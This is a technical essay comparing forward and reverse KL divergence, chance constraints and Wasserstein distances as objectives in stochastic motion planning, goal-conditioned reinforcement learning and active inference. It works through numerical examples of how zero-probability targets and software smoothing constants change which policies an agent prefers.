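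Another demonstration has a goal with two peaks. Under the reverse cross-entropy, the car goes to one of them, depending on the optimiser's starting guess. Under the forward cross-entropy, the path ends between the peaks, where the goal density is low, because the forward score penalises giving little density to any part of the goal, and a single bell curve covers two distant peaks best when centred between them. Conkey and Hermans say that the reverse cross-entropy is preferable for most planning problems of this kind, but that the forward one may suit a robot that must stay near several places at once, as in surveillance.

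A designer can't always follow this advice. Suppose the goal is to park in either of two bays, each two metres wide, with centres six metres apart. The goal distribution is zero outside the bays, so Gaussian noise makes the reverse scores infinite, and only the forward scores can be used to compare plans. If the final position has a standard deviation of half a metre, aiming for the middle of one bay succeeds about 95% of the time and has a forward KL of 35.5 nats. Aiming halfway between the bays has a much better score, 17.5 nats, but ends in a bay only about once in 16,000 attempts.

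Conkey and Hermans do report repeated trials, but with goals that have full support, so these trials do not test the forward repair. In one experiment, the planner chooses the starting position and velocity of a rolling ball, and a patch on the ground makes the ball's motion less predictable. The goal is a fairly wide Gaussian. The planner that minimised reverse KL sent the ball close to the patch, so that the extra noise would spread its final positions to match the goal. Over 500 simulated rolls, the final distribution had a divergence of 0.80 from the goal. The planner that minimised cross-entropy avoided the patch and produced a tighter cluster, with a divergence of 2.27. Someone who only wanted the ball near the centre would choose the second plan, despite its worse match.

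### Landing in the region and covering it evenly

Conkey and Hermans claim that for a uniform goal, minimising the forward cross-entropy is the same as maximising the chance of landing in the region. Their derivation correctly shows that the planner maximises the integral of log q over the region, but the next line drops the logarithm. The result is the integral of q, which is the chance of landing in the region but is a different quantity from the integral of log q. The paper they cite for the equivalence, *A Probabilistic Particle-Control Approximation of Chance-Constrained Stochastic Predictive Control* (Blackmore, Ono and colleagues, 2010), defines the probability of an event as the integral of the density, without a logarithm.

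A region with two points shows the difference. Plan A reaches the first point with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.001, so it succeeds 90.1% of the time. Plan B reaches each with probability 0.3, so it succeeds 60% of the time. But the forward KL from the uniform goal (0.5, 0.5) is 2.81 nats for plan A and 0.51 for plan B, so a planner that minimises it chooses plan B despite its lower success rate.

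For a uniform goal p over a region G, forward KL splits exactly into two parts:

KL(p||q) = −log S + KL(p||q_G).

Here S is the chance of finishing in the region, and q_G is the robot's distribution over final positions when it succeeds. The first part penalises failure, and the second penalises reaching some positions in the region more often than others. Conkey and Hermans introduce the uniform distribution to express that the designer has no preference among positions in the region, but forward KL penalises the robot unless it covers them all evenly.

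The same thing happens with Gaussian noise and a single parking bay. Suppose the robot can aim for the middle of the two-metre bay either precisely, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, or loosely, with a standard deviation of 0.58 metres.

| Plan | Chance of success | Penalty for failure (nats) | Penalty for uneven coverage (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.9, 0.001) | 90.1% | 0.10 | 2.71 | 2.81 |
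| B: (0.3, 0.3) | 60% | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Precise parking | over 99.9999% | 0.00 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| Loose parking | about 92% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The loose approach misses the bay about one time in twelve, but forward KL ranks it above one that misses less than once in a million attempts.

The formula also partly justifies using forward KL. Its second part is never negative, so the chance of success is always at least exp(−KL), and a low score guarantees a reasonable chance of success. Plan B's score of 0.51 guarantees 60%, which is exactly its actual success rate. A high score shows little about the chance of success, since plan A's score guarantees only 6% but the plan succeeds 90.1% of the time.

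The car demonstrations would not have revealed the problem. Conkey and Hermans note that the spread of the car's final position depended mostly on the length of the plan, so the planner had little control over how precisely the car arrived. When the spread is fixed and the region is a rectangle, the planner should aim for the centre under either objective. The two objectives can favour different plans when the planner can affect the spread or when the region is in several pieces, so reversing the divergence changes the goal as well as removing the infinity.

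### Limiting the chance of failure

A designer who wants the robot to finish in the region at least nine times in ten can use a chance constraint, which requires the probability of failure to be no more than a chosen number, δ. Blackmore and colleagues count both missing the goal region and hitting an obstacle as failures, and look for the optimal plan that meets the constraint. They allow some failures because random disturbances usually make it impossible to prevent them all. With δ = 0.1, plan A is acceptable, since it fails 9.9% of the time, and plan B is not.

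For a region goal, the infinite penalty in reverse KL acts like a chance constraint with δ = 0, which no plan can meet under Gaussian noise. Raising δ relaxes the requirement in units a designer can interpret. The constraint also caps the failure rate, which a tiny target probability did not do for the parcel robot. But it does not penalize failure below the cap, so if cutting a corner saves fuel, the planner may keep cutting until the failure probability reaches δ. Some active inference agents combine a target distribution with a chance constraint.

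To estimate the failure rate, Blackmore and colleagues draw many random samples of the starting state and the disturbances, and predict one path for each. If the plan must succeed 90% of the time, at most 10% of the sampled paths may fail. The estimate becomes exact as the number of samples grows. Rare failures, such as a vehicle's brakes giving out, might not appear in a small sample, so the method can sample them more often than they really happen and give each one less weight. The sampling distribution must give positive probability to everything that could really happen, because a failure given zero probability would never be sampled and the estimate would omit it, even though it could still occur.

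The constraint also depends on the model that predicts the paths. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, address robots whose true motion differs from the model. They run plans on 100 practice problems and measure how far the robot strays from each predicted path. They calculate a safety margin from these errors, then shrink the goal region and enlarge the obstacles by that amount. They prove that a plan that works in the tightened problem will work on the real system with at least the required probability. This guarantee is an average over problems of the same kind, so a hard problem may have a higher failure rate.

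In their simulations of a quadrotor, a small flying robot with four propellers, plans made with a required success rate of 90% succeeded every time, while plans made without the margin succeeded about 55% of the time on the same problems. These figures exclude problems for which the method found no plan. Those problems became more common as the required success rate rose, because a larger margin leaves less of the goal region to aim for. In these cases, the designer at least learns that the planner found no acceptable plan.

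Another weakness is that many planners check the constraint only at fixed moments. *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (2026) reports tests at the times in between. In these tests, discrete-time planners broke their chance constraints more often as the environment became more complex, and never satisfied them in the most constrained one.

### Later planners with goal distributions

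Some later work keeps the goal distribution but does not use KL. In covariance steering, the designer specifies the mean and covariance that the robot's final state should have. *Nonlinear Stochastic Density Steering via Gaussian Mixture Schrodinger Bridges and Multiple Linearizations* (2026) describes the standard problem of reaching both exactly with the least control effort. In *Fixed Horizon Linear Quadratic Covariance Steering in Continuous Time* (2025), the final covariance may differ from the desired one, with a penalty that depends on the mismatch.

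Other planners use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into another. It can stay finite when the two distributions have no outcomes in common, and it grows as the robot finishes farther from the region. *Optimal Transport-Based Decentralized Multi-Agent Distribution Matching* (2026) uses it to steer a group of agents towards a target distribution.

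Zhong, Golestaneh and Chamzas (2026), in *Terminal Matters*, use the Wasserstein distance for a single robot with a goal region, partly because they find a required success probability hard to choose in advance. The planner may find no plan if the required probability is too high, and may accept a poor one if it is too low. Their planner, KiTe, adds a cost for the Wasserstein distance W between the robot's predicted final distribution and the centre of the region. For a Gaussian, W² is the squared distance from the predicted mean to the centre, plus the variances in each direction. They prove that the chance of finishing within a radius r of the centre is at least 1 − W²/r².

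This bound can be very loose. If the predicted mean is 10 centimetres off centre and the standard deviation is 10 centimetres in each of two directions, the bound for a radius of 50 centimetres is 88%, but the true chance of finishing inside is above 99.9%. Unlike forward KL, the Wasserstein cost W² always falls when the robot's stopping points cluster more tightly around the same mean. But it can still rank a less reliable plan above a more reliable one. A robot that always stops 0.9r from the centre always succeeds and has a W² of 0.81r². A robot that stops at the centre 90% of the time and 2r away otherwise has a W² of only 0.4r², even though it fails 10% of the time.

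In a simulated parking task with 20 starting positions and five attempts from each, KiTe had the highest success rate of the planners that Zhong and colleagues compared. It also had the highest success rate in tests where a robot pushed objects into place, including some with a real robot. But in the parking task, a simpler version that used only the distance from the predicted mean to the goal did about as well, even though it ignores the spread and gives no guarantee. KiTe also kept a chance constraint that required the robot to avoid collisions with a probability of at least 95%.

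## A learning agent whose target is a single goal state

Conkey and Hermans's planner had a model of the robot's motion, so it could predict where each plan would end. Many agents have no such model and learn by trial and error. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent receives a goal state, such as a position in a maze, and earns a reward of one there and zero everywhere else. An agent that starts with random moves may never reach the goal, in which case every attempt earns zero.

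*f-Policy Gradients* (Agarwal, Stone and colleagues, 2023) replaces this reward with a target distribution over states and trains the agent to minimise a divergence between that target and the distribution of states it visits. The method is meant to guide the agent even before it first reaches the goal, but the target puts all its probability on the goal and zero on every other state.

### Matching the states an agent visits

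Here q(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s. Suppose each attempt lasts 100 steps, the agent can stay at the goal once it arrives, and the shortest route passes through ten other states. Even the best policy spends a tenth of its time where the target is zero, so reverse KL is infinite for every policy, as it was for the parcel robot on the wet floor. Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues had already used the same target in *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and noted that an agent can match it only by starting at the goal.

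Agarwal and colleagues consider a whole family of measures, the f-divergences, which includes both directions of KL. Each is defined by a convex function f with f(1) = 0. If the agent spends a share h of its time at the goal, the divergence is

D = f(h) + f′(∞)·(1 − h).

The constant f′(∞), the slope of f at very large values, is the penalty per unit of leakage. It is infinite for reverse KL and for the chi-squared divergence, which averages squared relative errors under the target. It is log 2 for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, and zero for forward KL, which reduces to −log h. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026), a paper on training language models, lists the same constants.

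When the constant is finite, Agarwal and colleagues prove that minimising the divergence gives the policy that spends the most time at the goal. The slope of D with respect to h is f′(h) − f′(∞), and the slope of a convex function never decreases, so more time at the goal never raises the divergence. The proof does not cover reverse KL or chi-squared. (Agarwal and colleagues call KL(q||p) "forward", so their "fkl" results are results for reverse KL.)

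### The signal before the first success

The agent learns by policy gradient. It makes a batch of attempts, sums the scores of the states visited in each, and makes the actions from high-scoring attempts more likely. Agarwal and colleagues derive a gradient in which each visited state scores −f′(q(s)/p(s)). For reverse KL this is log p(s) − log q(s) − 1, so a state scores higher if it has a higher probability under the target or if the agent visits it less often. They stress on a poster about the method that the score is a weight and not a reward, since it changes whenever the policy does.

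Where the target distribution is zero, the score is −f′(∞), which is minus infinity for reverse KL and chi-squared, −0.69 for Jensen–Shannon and zero for forward KL. Under each divergence, every state other than the goal gets the same score. Until an attempt reaches the goal, all attempts have the same total score, so the agent has no basis for making one action more likely than another.

Agarwal and colleagues show that following the exact gradient for a single-state target increases the expected number of visits to the goal, which is what the original reward measured. A finite divergence therefore removes the infinity, but the agent still has to find the goal by luck, and the guidance that Agarwal and colleagues promise comes from changing the target.

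### Clipping the zeros

Their first change is a form of smoothing that replaces each zero with a small constant. The table compares the scores for a constant of 10⁻⁶ with the score for an exact zero.

| Divergence | Target exactly zero | Clipped, 10% of visits | Clipped, 0.1% of visits | Goal, 1% of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | −∞ | −12.5 | −7.9 | 3.6 |
| Chi-squared | −∞ | −100,000 | −1,000 | 1.0 |
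| Jensen–Shannon | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.692 | 3.9 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 100 |

Before the first success, only the two middle columns matter. Under reverse KL, the rarely visited state scores 4.6 more than the one the agent visits a hundred times as often. This difference is log 100 regardless of the clipping constant, and it makes the agent spread out until it comes across the goal. Chi-squared favors the rarely visited state even more strongly. Under Jensen–Shannon and forward KL, the two states differ by only about 0.001. These divergences stay finite at a zero because they limit the penalty for visiting states where the target is low, and that limit also shrinks the difference between the scores. Under all four divergences, the scores at this stage reflect only where the agent has and hasn't been, so they give no information about where the goal is.

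With reverse KL, clipping the target does not always produce the optimal policy, although Agarwal and colleagues write that it does. In the earlier example of 100-step attempts, suppose there is a second, longer route to the goal through eleven states, none of them on the first route. An agent that always takes the shorter route has a divergence of 0.83 nats from the clipped target. An agent that chooses between the routes at random has a divergence of 0.80 nats, because it spreads its travelling time over more states. Minimizing the divergence therefore favours sometimes taking the longer route. After clipping, forward KL is infinite for any policy that leaves some state unvisited.

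### A wide target around the goal

The other change spreads the target around the goal. If p(s) is proportional to exp(−d), where d is a distance from the goal, the target corresponds to a reward of −d. A Gaussian target gives the squared straight-line distance, and a Laplacian target gives the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences along each coordinate. Minimising reverse KL then rewards the agent for being near the goal and for visiting many states. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish visiting many states from the more common practice of rewarding varied actions, since an agent can act at random and still stay in one small area.

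The target can be too narrow to guide learning. In one simulated robot arm task, the target was a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.02. A point 0.4 away from the goal is 20 standard deviations out, where the log-density is 200 nats below the peak. Reverse KL scores still increase towards the goal at that distance. Forward KL scores depend on p/q, which the factor of e⁻²⁰⁰ makes effectively zero.

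Straight-line distance also misleads an agent when a wall is in the way. Durugkar and colleagues tested this in a 10-by-10 grid where the goal was inside a room and the agent had to walk around it to find the door. An agent rewarded for straight-line closeness, which they treat as equivalent to a Gaussian target, never reached the goal, even with up to five times as many interactions as their own method had. Agarwal and colleagues' reverse-KL agent found the way round in the same grid, probably because its reward for visiting new states gave it a reason to leave the spot nearest the goal.

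In *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé (2026) train a policy to adjust the settings of an image generator as it turns random noise into a picture. They argue that the method of Agarwal and colleagues has high-variance gradients on long trajectories because it concentrates on the final state. They instead use a series of targets, made of real images with less noise added at each stage of generation, so the early targets are broad and the last is sharp. On one set of small images, a single training run used up to 18 times less computation than a grid search over the settings.

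### Which divergences worked

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method in the grid, in three continuous mazes of increasing size, and on a robot-arm reaching task. Outside the grid, they plotted success rates averaged over 100 episodes and three training runs. With so few runs, small gaps between methods are weak evidence of a real difference, but several gaps were large.

In the grid, the agents trained with reverse KL and forward KL both got around the wall within 500 policy updates. The agent trained with GAIL, which trains a classifier to tell the agent's states from goal states, did not. The forward-KL agent ended up with the optimal pattern of visits, while the reverse-KL agent kept wandering, as expected from the entropy term in its objective.

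In the mazes, reverse KL did best of the f-divergences and chi-squared came second. Neither has the optimality guarantee, and both become infinite if the agent visits a state to which the target assigns zero probability. The divergences with a guarantee did worse, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to the need for exploration in large mazes. This explanation fits the flat middle columns of the table. In these experiments the researchers estimated both distributions by smoothing over samples, so the agents did not encounter exact zeros.

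In the two larger mazes, reverse KL also beat the shaping rewards it was compared with, including GAIL and two related classifier-based methods. Several of those rewards did worse than the plain goal reward. Using the reverse-KL score as an ordinary reward in a standard algorithm also worked poorly. Reverse KL again beat GAIL, with more consistent results, when the starting points were moved far from the goals and on the reaching task. A practical drawback is that the method needs fresh attempts from roughly the current policy and cannot reuse much old experience.

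### Broad targets for exploration

Broad targets can also be useful. In *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) minimise reverse KL to a broad target, usually uniform, so that an agent learns to explore before anyone gives it a task. The agent's score is log p(s) − log q(s), which is the same reverse-KL signal without the constant. They calculate it by alternating between fitting a model of the visited states and training the agent against that model. They average over past versions of both the model and the agent because, without averaging, the agent swung back and forth between the two halves of a small grid.

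According to the paper, a roboticist might give dangerous states small target values, which penalizes these states without forbidding them. In one task, a simulated arm moves a block around a table, and the target gives low probability to states where the block has fallen off. The task uses a weight of 20, which corresponds to a penalty of 20 nats per such state. Episodes last at most 50 steps and end when the block falls, so a fall on the last step takes up 2% of the episode and adds a penalty of at most about 0.4 nats. The agent would gain about as much by covering 50% more of the table.

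The explored states helped with later tasks. When the agent had to find an unknown goal position for the block, its success rate was 20% higher than the next best method's, and it reached that method's level in a quarter as many episodes. On a real three-fingered hand, policies trained in simulation turned a valve through a wider range of angles than policies trained with a standard algorithm that rewards varied actions.

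Lee and colleagues also work out the best exploration target when the agent knows only the probability of each possible goal. The agent should explore in proportion to the square roots of those probabilities. Suppose the goal is in one of two places, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and the agent visits one place per episode. Exploring in proportion to the square roots, about 0.91 and 0.09, finds the goal in 1.2 episodes on average, compared with two if the agent matches the original probabilities. If the target gave the unlikely place a probability of zero, the average would be infinite, because the agent would never find a goal that was there.

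All this assumes the designer can write down a target. *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers the case where the agent must discover the rewarding states itself and should then visit them all about equally often.

### Using the distance between states

The Wasserstein distance, which the KiTe planner used for a goal region, can also guide an agent that has never reached its goal. For a single goal state, it is the average distance from the visited states to the goal. It is two for an agent that stays two steps from the goal and ten for one that stays ten steps away, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum for both.

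Calculating the Wasserstein distance requires a distance between states, and straight-line distance is a poor choice because it ignores walls. Durugkar and colleagues instead use the expected number of moves to the goal under the current policy. Computing this directly would be as hard as evaluating the policy, so they train a neural network to assign a score to each state. Training raises the score at the goal, lowers it at the states the agent visits, and penalises changes of more than one in a single move. The agent's reward is the score of its new state, minus a constant.

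They prove that if moves have predictable results, the policy with the smallest Wasserstein distance also has the highest discounted reward. If the results are random, the two policies can differ. Suppose one policy always reaches the goal in ten steps and another takes either one step or 19, with equal probability. If rewards lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay, the second policy has the higher expected reward, 0.52 against 0.35. But the first has the smaller Wasserstein distance, 4.1 against 5.7. A designer who cares about reliable arrival may well prefer the Wasserstein ranking, but minimizing that distance is a different objective from maximizing the original reward.

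In the walled grid, their agent found the goal after 100 updates. They then tested four simulated robot-arm tasks, with six training runs each, replacing the single-state target with a narrow Gaussian. Their method had significantly higher odds of success than the plain goal reward on all four tasks, by a factor of about 130 for pushing an object but only 1.8 for sliding one. They also compared their method with a reward based on the true distance to the goal. They report similar odds on three of the four tasks, but their statistical table supports this only for the version that added the plain goal reward. The learned reward alone did significantly worse than the distance-based reward on two tasks.

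Durugkar and colleagues also found that an imitation-learning method based on forward KL failed completely on the arm tasks. They suspect that the agent stayed just short of the goal because it received positive reward there and reaching the goal ended the episode. When they rescaled the reward so that it was always negative, the method performed as well as theirs. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but here it could determine whether the agent finished the task.

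A finite distance is only useful if the agent can estimate it. In Agarwal and colleagues' harder mazes, where the starting points were far from the goals, the Wasserstein method did worse than reverse KL. They attribute this to the method's need for experience near the goal, without which its learned estimates are unreliable. Durugkar and Stone worked on both methods, so the result is unlikely to be due to a poor understanding of the older one.

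*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys the use of these distances throughout reinforcement learning. In *Occupancy Reward Shaping*, Venugopal, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply one to agents that learn from recorded behaviour and cannot experiment. They train a model to predict which states tend to follow each action, and reward actions whose future states are closer to the goal in squared Wasserstein distance. Because the predicted states follow possible routes, the reward can account for walls.

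On 13 simulated navigation, manipulation and puzzle tasks, the method's average success rate was 44.2%, compared with 20.0% for the same algorithm with only the goal reward. SMORE, which matches distributions of visited states without using a Wasserstein distance, averaged 2.8%. Rewarding straight-line closeness to the goal did worse than giving no extra reward. In the largest maze, an algorithm that sets intermediate goals succeeded 72% of the time, compared with the method's 56%.

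Venugopal and colleagues expect the agent to struggle with tasks like a long combination lock, where very few sequences of actions succeed. Almost every state in such a task is far from the goal, so the distances are finite but nearly equal, and they again give the agent little guidance.

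## Active inference agents with hard and soft preferences

Active inference is a neuroscience theory, developed mainly by Karl Friston, that treats perception, learning and action as one process. An organism has a model that predicts what it will sense. When a prediction is wrong, the organism can revise the model or act to make the prediction come true. Both reduce free energy, an upper bound on surprise. Surprise is the negative log-probability of a sensation under the model. The theory represents goals as predictions, so an animal that predicts a normal body temperature will look for shade when it gets hot.

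Researchers also use active inference to build artificial agents. Instead of a reward, the agent has a preference distribution over states or observations, which is its target distribution. The agent's score includes the reverse KL from its predictions to its preferences, so a zero in the preferences has the same effect as a zero in the parcel robot's target.

### Expected free energy

In active inference, a policy is usually a fixed sequence of actions. The agent compares policies by their expected free energy, which Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, write as a sum over future time steps of

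G = risk + ambiguity − novelty.

Risk is KL(q||p), where q is the agent's prediction of its state under the policy and p is the preference distribution. Ambiguity is the agent's average uncertainty about what it will observe in the states it expects to reach. Novelty is how much the agent expects to learn about its sensors and the effects of its actions. The agent gives each policy a probability proportional to exp(−G − F), where F is lower for policies that better explain the observations so far.

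If a policy might lead to a state with preference zero, the policy's risk is infinite, so its probability is zero no matter how much novelty it offers. If every policy might lead to such a state, all the exponentials are zero, and the program has to divide zero by zero to turn them into probabilities.

### What software does with a zero

Programmers avoid this error by adding a small constant before taking logarithms, as in the code for *IncentRL*. The constant is 10⁻¹⁶ in SPM, the MATLAB package used for much of the early work, and in pymdp, a Python package that copies most of its basic functions from SPM. In both packages, a preference probability set to zero therefore carries a penalty of 36.8 nats.

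Suppose one policy always ends in the preferred state and another ends in a forbidden state one time in ten. With the added constant, the second policy's risk is 3.4 nats higher. Other things being equal, the agent assigns the second policy 1/29 the probability of the first, but does not rule it out.

One example in *Active Inference Tutorial Scripts*, by Smith, Friston and Whyte, uses exp(−16). This is about one in nine million, a billion times larger than the similar-looking 10⁻¹⁶, and the penalty is only 16 nats. Using exp(−16) instead of 10⁻¹⁶ would raise the breakage rate the parcel robot accepts in exchange for an even split from about 1.2% to 3.2%.

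The example has two possible observations, with preferences (1, 0). One policy leads to predicted observations of (0.82, 0.18) and the other to (0.5, 0.5). The script calculates risks of 2.41 and 7.31 nats, so the agent favours the first policy.

A zero in the code may also be a score rather than a probability. In their simulation of a simple choice task, Smith and colleagues enter preferences as scores, which the program exponentiates and rescales into probabilities. Their script for fitting the model to people's choices starts with scores of 0 for no result, −1 for a loss and 5 for a win. The resulting probabilities are about 0.7%, 0.2% and 99.1%, so the agent prefers the outcome scored 0 to a loss.

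### Four kinds of agent in a small grid

Torresan and colleagues tested how the choice of preferences affects behaviour, a question they say researchers have largely overlooked. Their agents start in the top left corner of a 3×3 grid, and their goal is the bottom right corner. The grid has no obstacles, and each move has a predictable result. The agents can see which cell they are in but have to learn what each action does. An episode has five time steps, enough for four moves. With four possible actions at each move, there are 256 policies. Six of them reach the goal, by moving right twice and down twice in some order.

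Torresan and colleagues trained four kinds of agents, ten of each, for 200 episodes. The agents had either hard preferences, which put almost all the probability on one cell, or soft preferences, which spread it according to each cell's distance from the goal. Some agents of each type also had intermediate goals that marked out a path, with a separate preference distribution for each time step. The others had the same preferences, centred on the final goal, at every step.

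The hard preferences gave the other cells near-zero probabilities, which the paper describes as "close to 0" without giving values. Exact zeros would have failed for agents without intermediate goals. None of the first three moves can end at the goal, so all 256 policies would have infinite risk. Agents with intermediate goals could avoid infinite risk by following the path exactly, but only after learning where each action leads. At the start, their predictions would be uncertain, so every policy would have infinite risk for them too.

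With intermediate goals, hard preferences worked best. All ten agents with hard preferences reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft preferences took longer to learn, and some still failed in several episodes after the 17th.

Without intermediate goals, both kinds of agent learned more slowly. Their success rate fell sharply around episode 50, then recovered, and in most later episodes at least 60% of the agents reached the goal. Torresan and colleagues report that agents with soft preferences reached the goal 15% of the time and those with hard preferences 14.2%. These figures appear to be shares of all time steps, since they refer to maps of how often the agents visited each cell. If so, the maximum is 20%, because an agent can be at the goal only at the last of the five steps, and the figures correspond to success in about 75% and 71% of episodes. This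 gap is weak evidence that soft preferences are better, because there were only ten agents of each kind and their performance swung widely during training.

Agents with intermediate goals settled on one route and learned less about the effects of their actions elsewhere in the grid. Agents without them made more mistakes but found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents without intermediate goals might cope better if a route became blocked, but they did not test this. The grid had no dangerous cells, so the experiment shows how hard preferences affect the search for a goal, but not how well they keep an agent away from harm.

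### Why an untried route can look less risky

Torresan and colleagues were puzzled to find that agents without intermediate goals sometimes rated failing policies as less risky than successful ones. They trace this to uncertainty. An agent that has rarely tried a policy makes a widely spread prediction about where it leads, and reverse KL favors widely spread predictions. Conkey and Hermans's planner sent a ball towards rough ground for the same reason, but the ball's motion there really was random, whereas Torresan's agents were uncertain because they lacked experience.

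Suppose the preferences give a probability of 10⁻⁶ to each cell except the goal, a penalty of 13.8 nats. A familiar route that always succeeds spends three steps in other cells and then reaches the goal, for a total risk of 41.4 nats. Suppose also that the agent knows nothing about another policy and considers all nine cells equally likely after every move. Each step then has a risk of (8/9) × 13.8 − log 9, or 10.1 nats, so the total over four steps is 40.3. The agent therefore rates the unknown policy as slightly less risky than the one that always succeeds.

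If the near-zeros are 10⁻¹⁶ instead, the order reverses, with totals of 110.5 nats for the successful route and 122.2 for the unknown one. The totals are equal when the near-zeros are about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. The values missing from the paper therefore matter, because two sets of preferences that are both "close to 0" can rank the same policies differently.

Torresan and colleagues recommend softer preferences as a way to limit the problem, but in this example they make it worse. If each cell's preference is proportional to exp(−d), where d is its distance from the goal in moves, the successful route has a risk of 9.3 nats and the unknown one only 2.5. Its spread lowers the unknown policy's risk by 8.8 nats whatever the preferences are, while softer preferences reduce its penalty for missing the goal. The experiment doesn't settle whether softer preferences help, because agents with soft preferences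 succeeded slightly more often overall, but those with hard preferences had a smaller drop around episode 50.

Other parts of the method limit the false advantage of unfamiliar policies. The F term counts against policies with very uncertain predictions, although in the experiment it did not always outweigh their low risk. To choose the next action, the agents add up the probabilities of all the policies that recommend each one, rather than simply following the most probable policy. All six successful policies begin by moving right or down, so together they can outweigh a single failing policy with a higher probability. When an agent tries an unfamiliar policy, it learns where the policy leads, and the false advantage disappears. Torresan and colleagues therefore describe the risk term as an additional, implicit drive to explore.

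### Preferences over noisy observations

The agents in the grid could see their exact position. Agents with unreliable sensors have to infer their state from observations, and designers often state preferences over the observations rather than the states. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can restrict which preferences are possible.

Researchers use four different formulas for expected free energy, including one that measures risk over states and another that measures it over observations. Champion and colleagues look for a single definition from which all four follow. They find one, but nobody has yet justified it, and it restricts preferences over observations to those compatible with the agent's sensor model. Another definition has a justification but leads to only two of the formulas, neither of which measures risk over observations.

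The restriction can be seen by writing one target for states and observations together. If this target uses the same sensor model as the agent's predictions, the target probability of an observation o must be

p(o) = Σ P(o|s) p(s),

where the sum is over states s, p(s) is the target probability of each state, and P(o|s) is the probability that the sensor gives reading o in that state.

Suppose the parcel robot has a camera that reports each parcel as "intact" or "broken" and is wrong 10% of the time, the same error rate as the sensor in Smith and colleagues' two-observation example. If the target probability of a broken parcel is t, the target probability of a "broken" reading is 0.9t + 0.1(1 − t) = 0.1 + 0.8t. This probability can't be lower than 0.1, because the camera reports one parcel in ten as broken even when none are. A target of zero for this reading would require t to be −0.125.

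The table compares three breakage rates. The target in the third column gives broken parcels zero probability. The target in the fourth gives "broken" readings zero probability, and the fifth uses the same target with 10⁻¹⁶ added. The last column uses (0.9, 0.1), the target for readings that matches a target of no broken parcels. All risks are in nats.

| Parcels broken | Readings ("intact", "broken") | Risk over states | Risk over readings, exact zero | Risk over readings, 10⁻¹⁶ added | Risk over readings, target (0.9, 0.1) |
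|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | infinite | 3.36 | 0 |
| 10% | (0.82, 0.18) | infinite | infinite | 6.16 | 0.03 |
| 50% | (0.5, 0.5) | infinite | infinite | 17.73 | 0.51 |

A zero for the "broken" reading gives even the perfect policy an infinite risk. The added constant restores the correct ranking of policies but leaves the perfect policy with a risk of 3.36 nats, which no behaviour can reduce. The compatible target (0.9, 0.1) gives the perfect policy a risk of zero, but it hardly penalises breakage. A robot that breaks one parcel in ten has a risk of only 0.03 nats. The camera's errors have the same effect as smoothing, because they turn a prohibition on broken parcels into a mild preference about readings.

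An observation can have a target probability of zero only if no state the target allows ever produces it. A camera that sometimes missed breakages but never reported an intact parcel as broken would meet this condition.

Applying the prohibition to states causes a different problem, because the robot is never sure what state a parcel is in. Suppose one parcel in a hundred arrives broken. After an "intact" reading, there is still a 0.11% chance that the parcel is broken. If the robot can't repair parcels, every policy has a nonzero predicted probability of ending with a broken one, so every policy has infinite risk, even if the parcel is intact.

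### Sharpening preferences without limit

Exact zeros also appear in a theoretical result that links active inference to ordinary reward maximisation. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), by Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues, considers environments where the agent can observe the state. It makes the preference for each state proportional to exp(βR), where R is the state's reward and β is the inverse of a temperature. As β goes to infinity (the zero-temperature limit), the preferences become uniform over the highest-reward states and zero elsewhere. The paper proves that in this limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward.

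The designer has to approach the limit through finite values of β. Suppose the goal has a reward of 1 and the only other state has a reward of 0. One policy reaches the goal 90% of the time and another 80%. At β = 1, the less reliable policy has the lower risk, by 0.08 nats, because its outcomes are more spread out. Above β = 1.75, the more reliable policy has the lower risk, and at β = 100 the difference is 9.8 nats. But if the designer writes the limiting target (1, 0) directly, both policies have infinite risk and the agent can't rank them by risk.

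In this limit, a state with slightly less than the highest reward gets the same zero as a disaster, so the zeros are also not prohibitions in the usual sense. Software can produce nearly the same result at a finite β if it adds a small constant to the probabilities before taking logarithms. Suppose a delivery on time has a reward of 1, a late delivery 0 and a broken parcel −1. At β = 40, the penalties for a late delivery and a broken parcel should be 40 and 80 nats, but adding 10⁻¹⁶ changes them to 36.80 and 36.84. An agent with these preferences would treat the two outcomes as almost equally bad, though the designer intended a large difference.

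### A drone with a limit on failure

*Chance-Constrained Active Inference* (van de Laar, Şenöz and colleagues, 2021) developed a method for including chance constraints, which cap the probability of failure, in active inference. There was no standard way to do this before. The method uses the Bethe free energy, which does not drive an agent to seek information.

The agent first predicts its future state without the constraint. If the probability of an unsafe state is above the cap ε, the method scales down the unsafe part of the prediction until its probability equals ε, and scales up the safe part so that the total remains 1. For example, if the cap is 1% and the predicted probability of an unsafe state is 16%, the method multiplies the unsafe part by 0.01/0.16, or about 0.06, and the safe part by 0.99/0.84, or about 1.18. It then approximates the result with a Gaussian, repeats the correction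 until the unsafe probability is close enough to the cap, and searches for an action that would produce the corrected prediction.

The correction is equivalent to penalizing unsafe states by an amount that depends on the prediction. In this example the penalty is 2.9 nats. It would be 4.6 nats if the prediction were 50% unsafe, and zero if the prediction were already within the cap. A near-zero preference has a fixed penalty, which may be too weak in one situation and unnecessarily strong in another.

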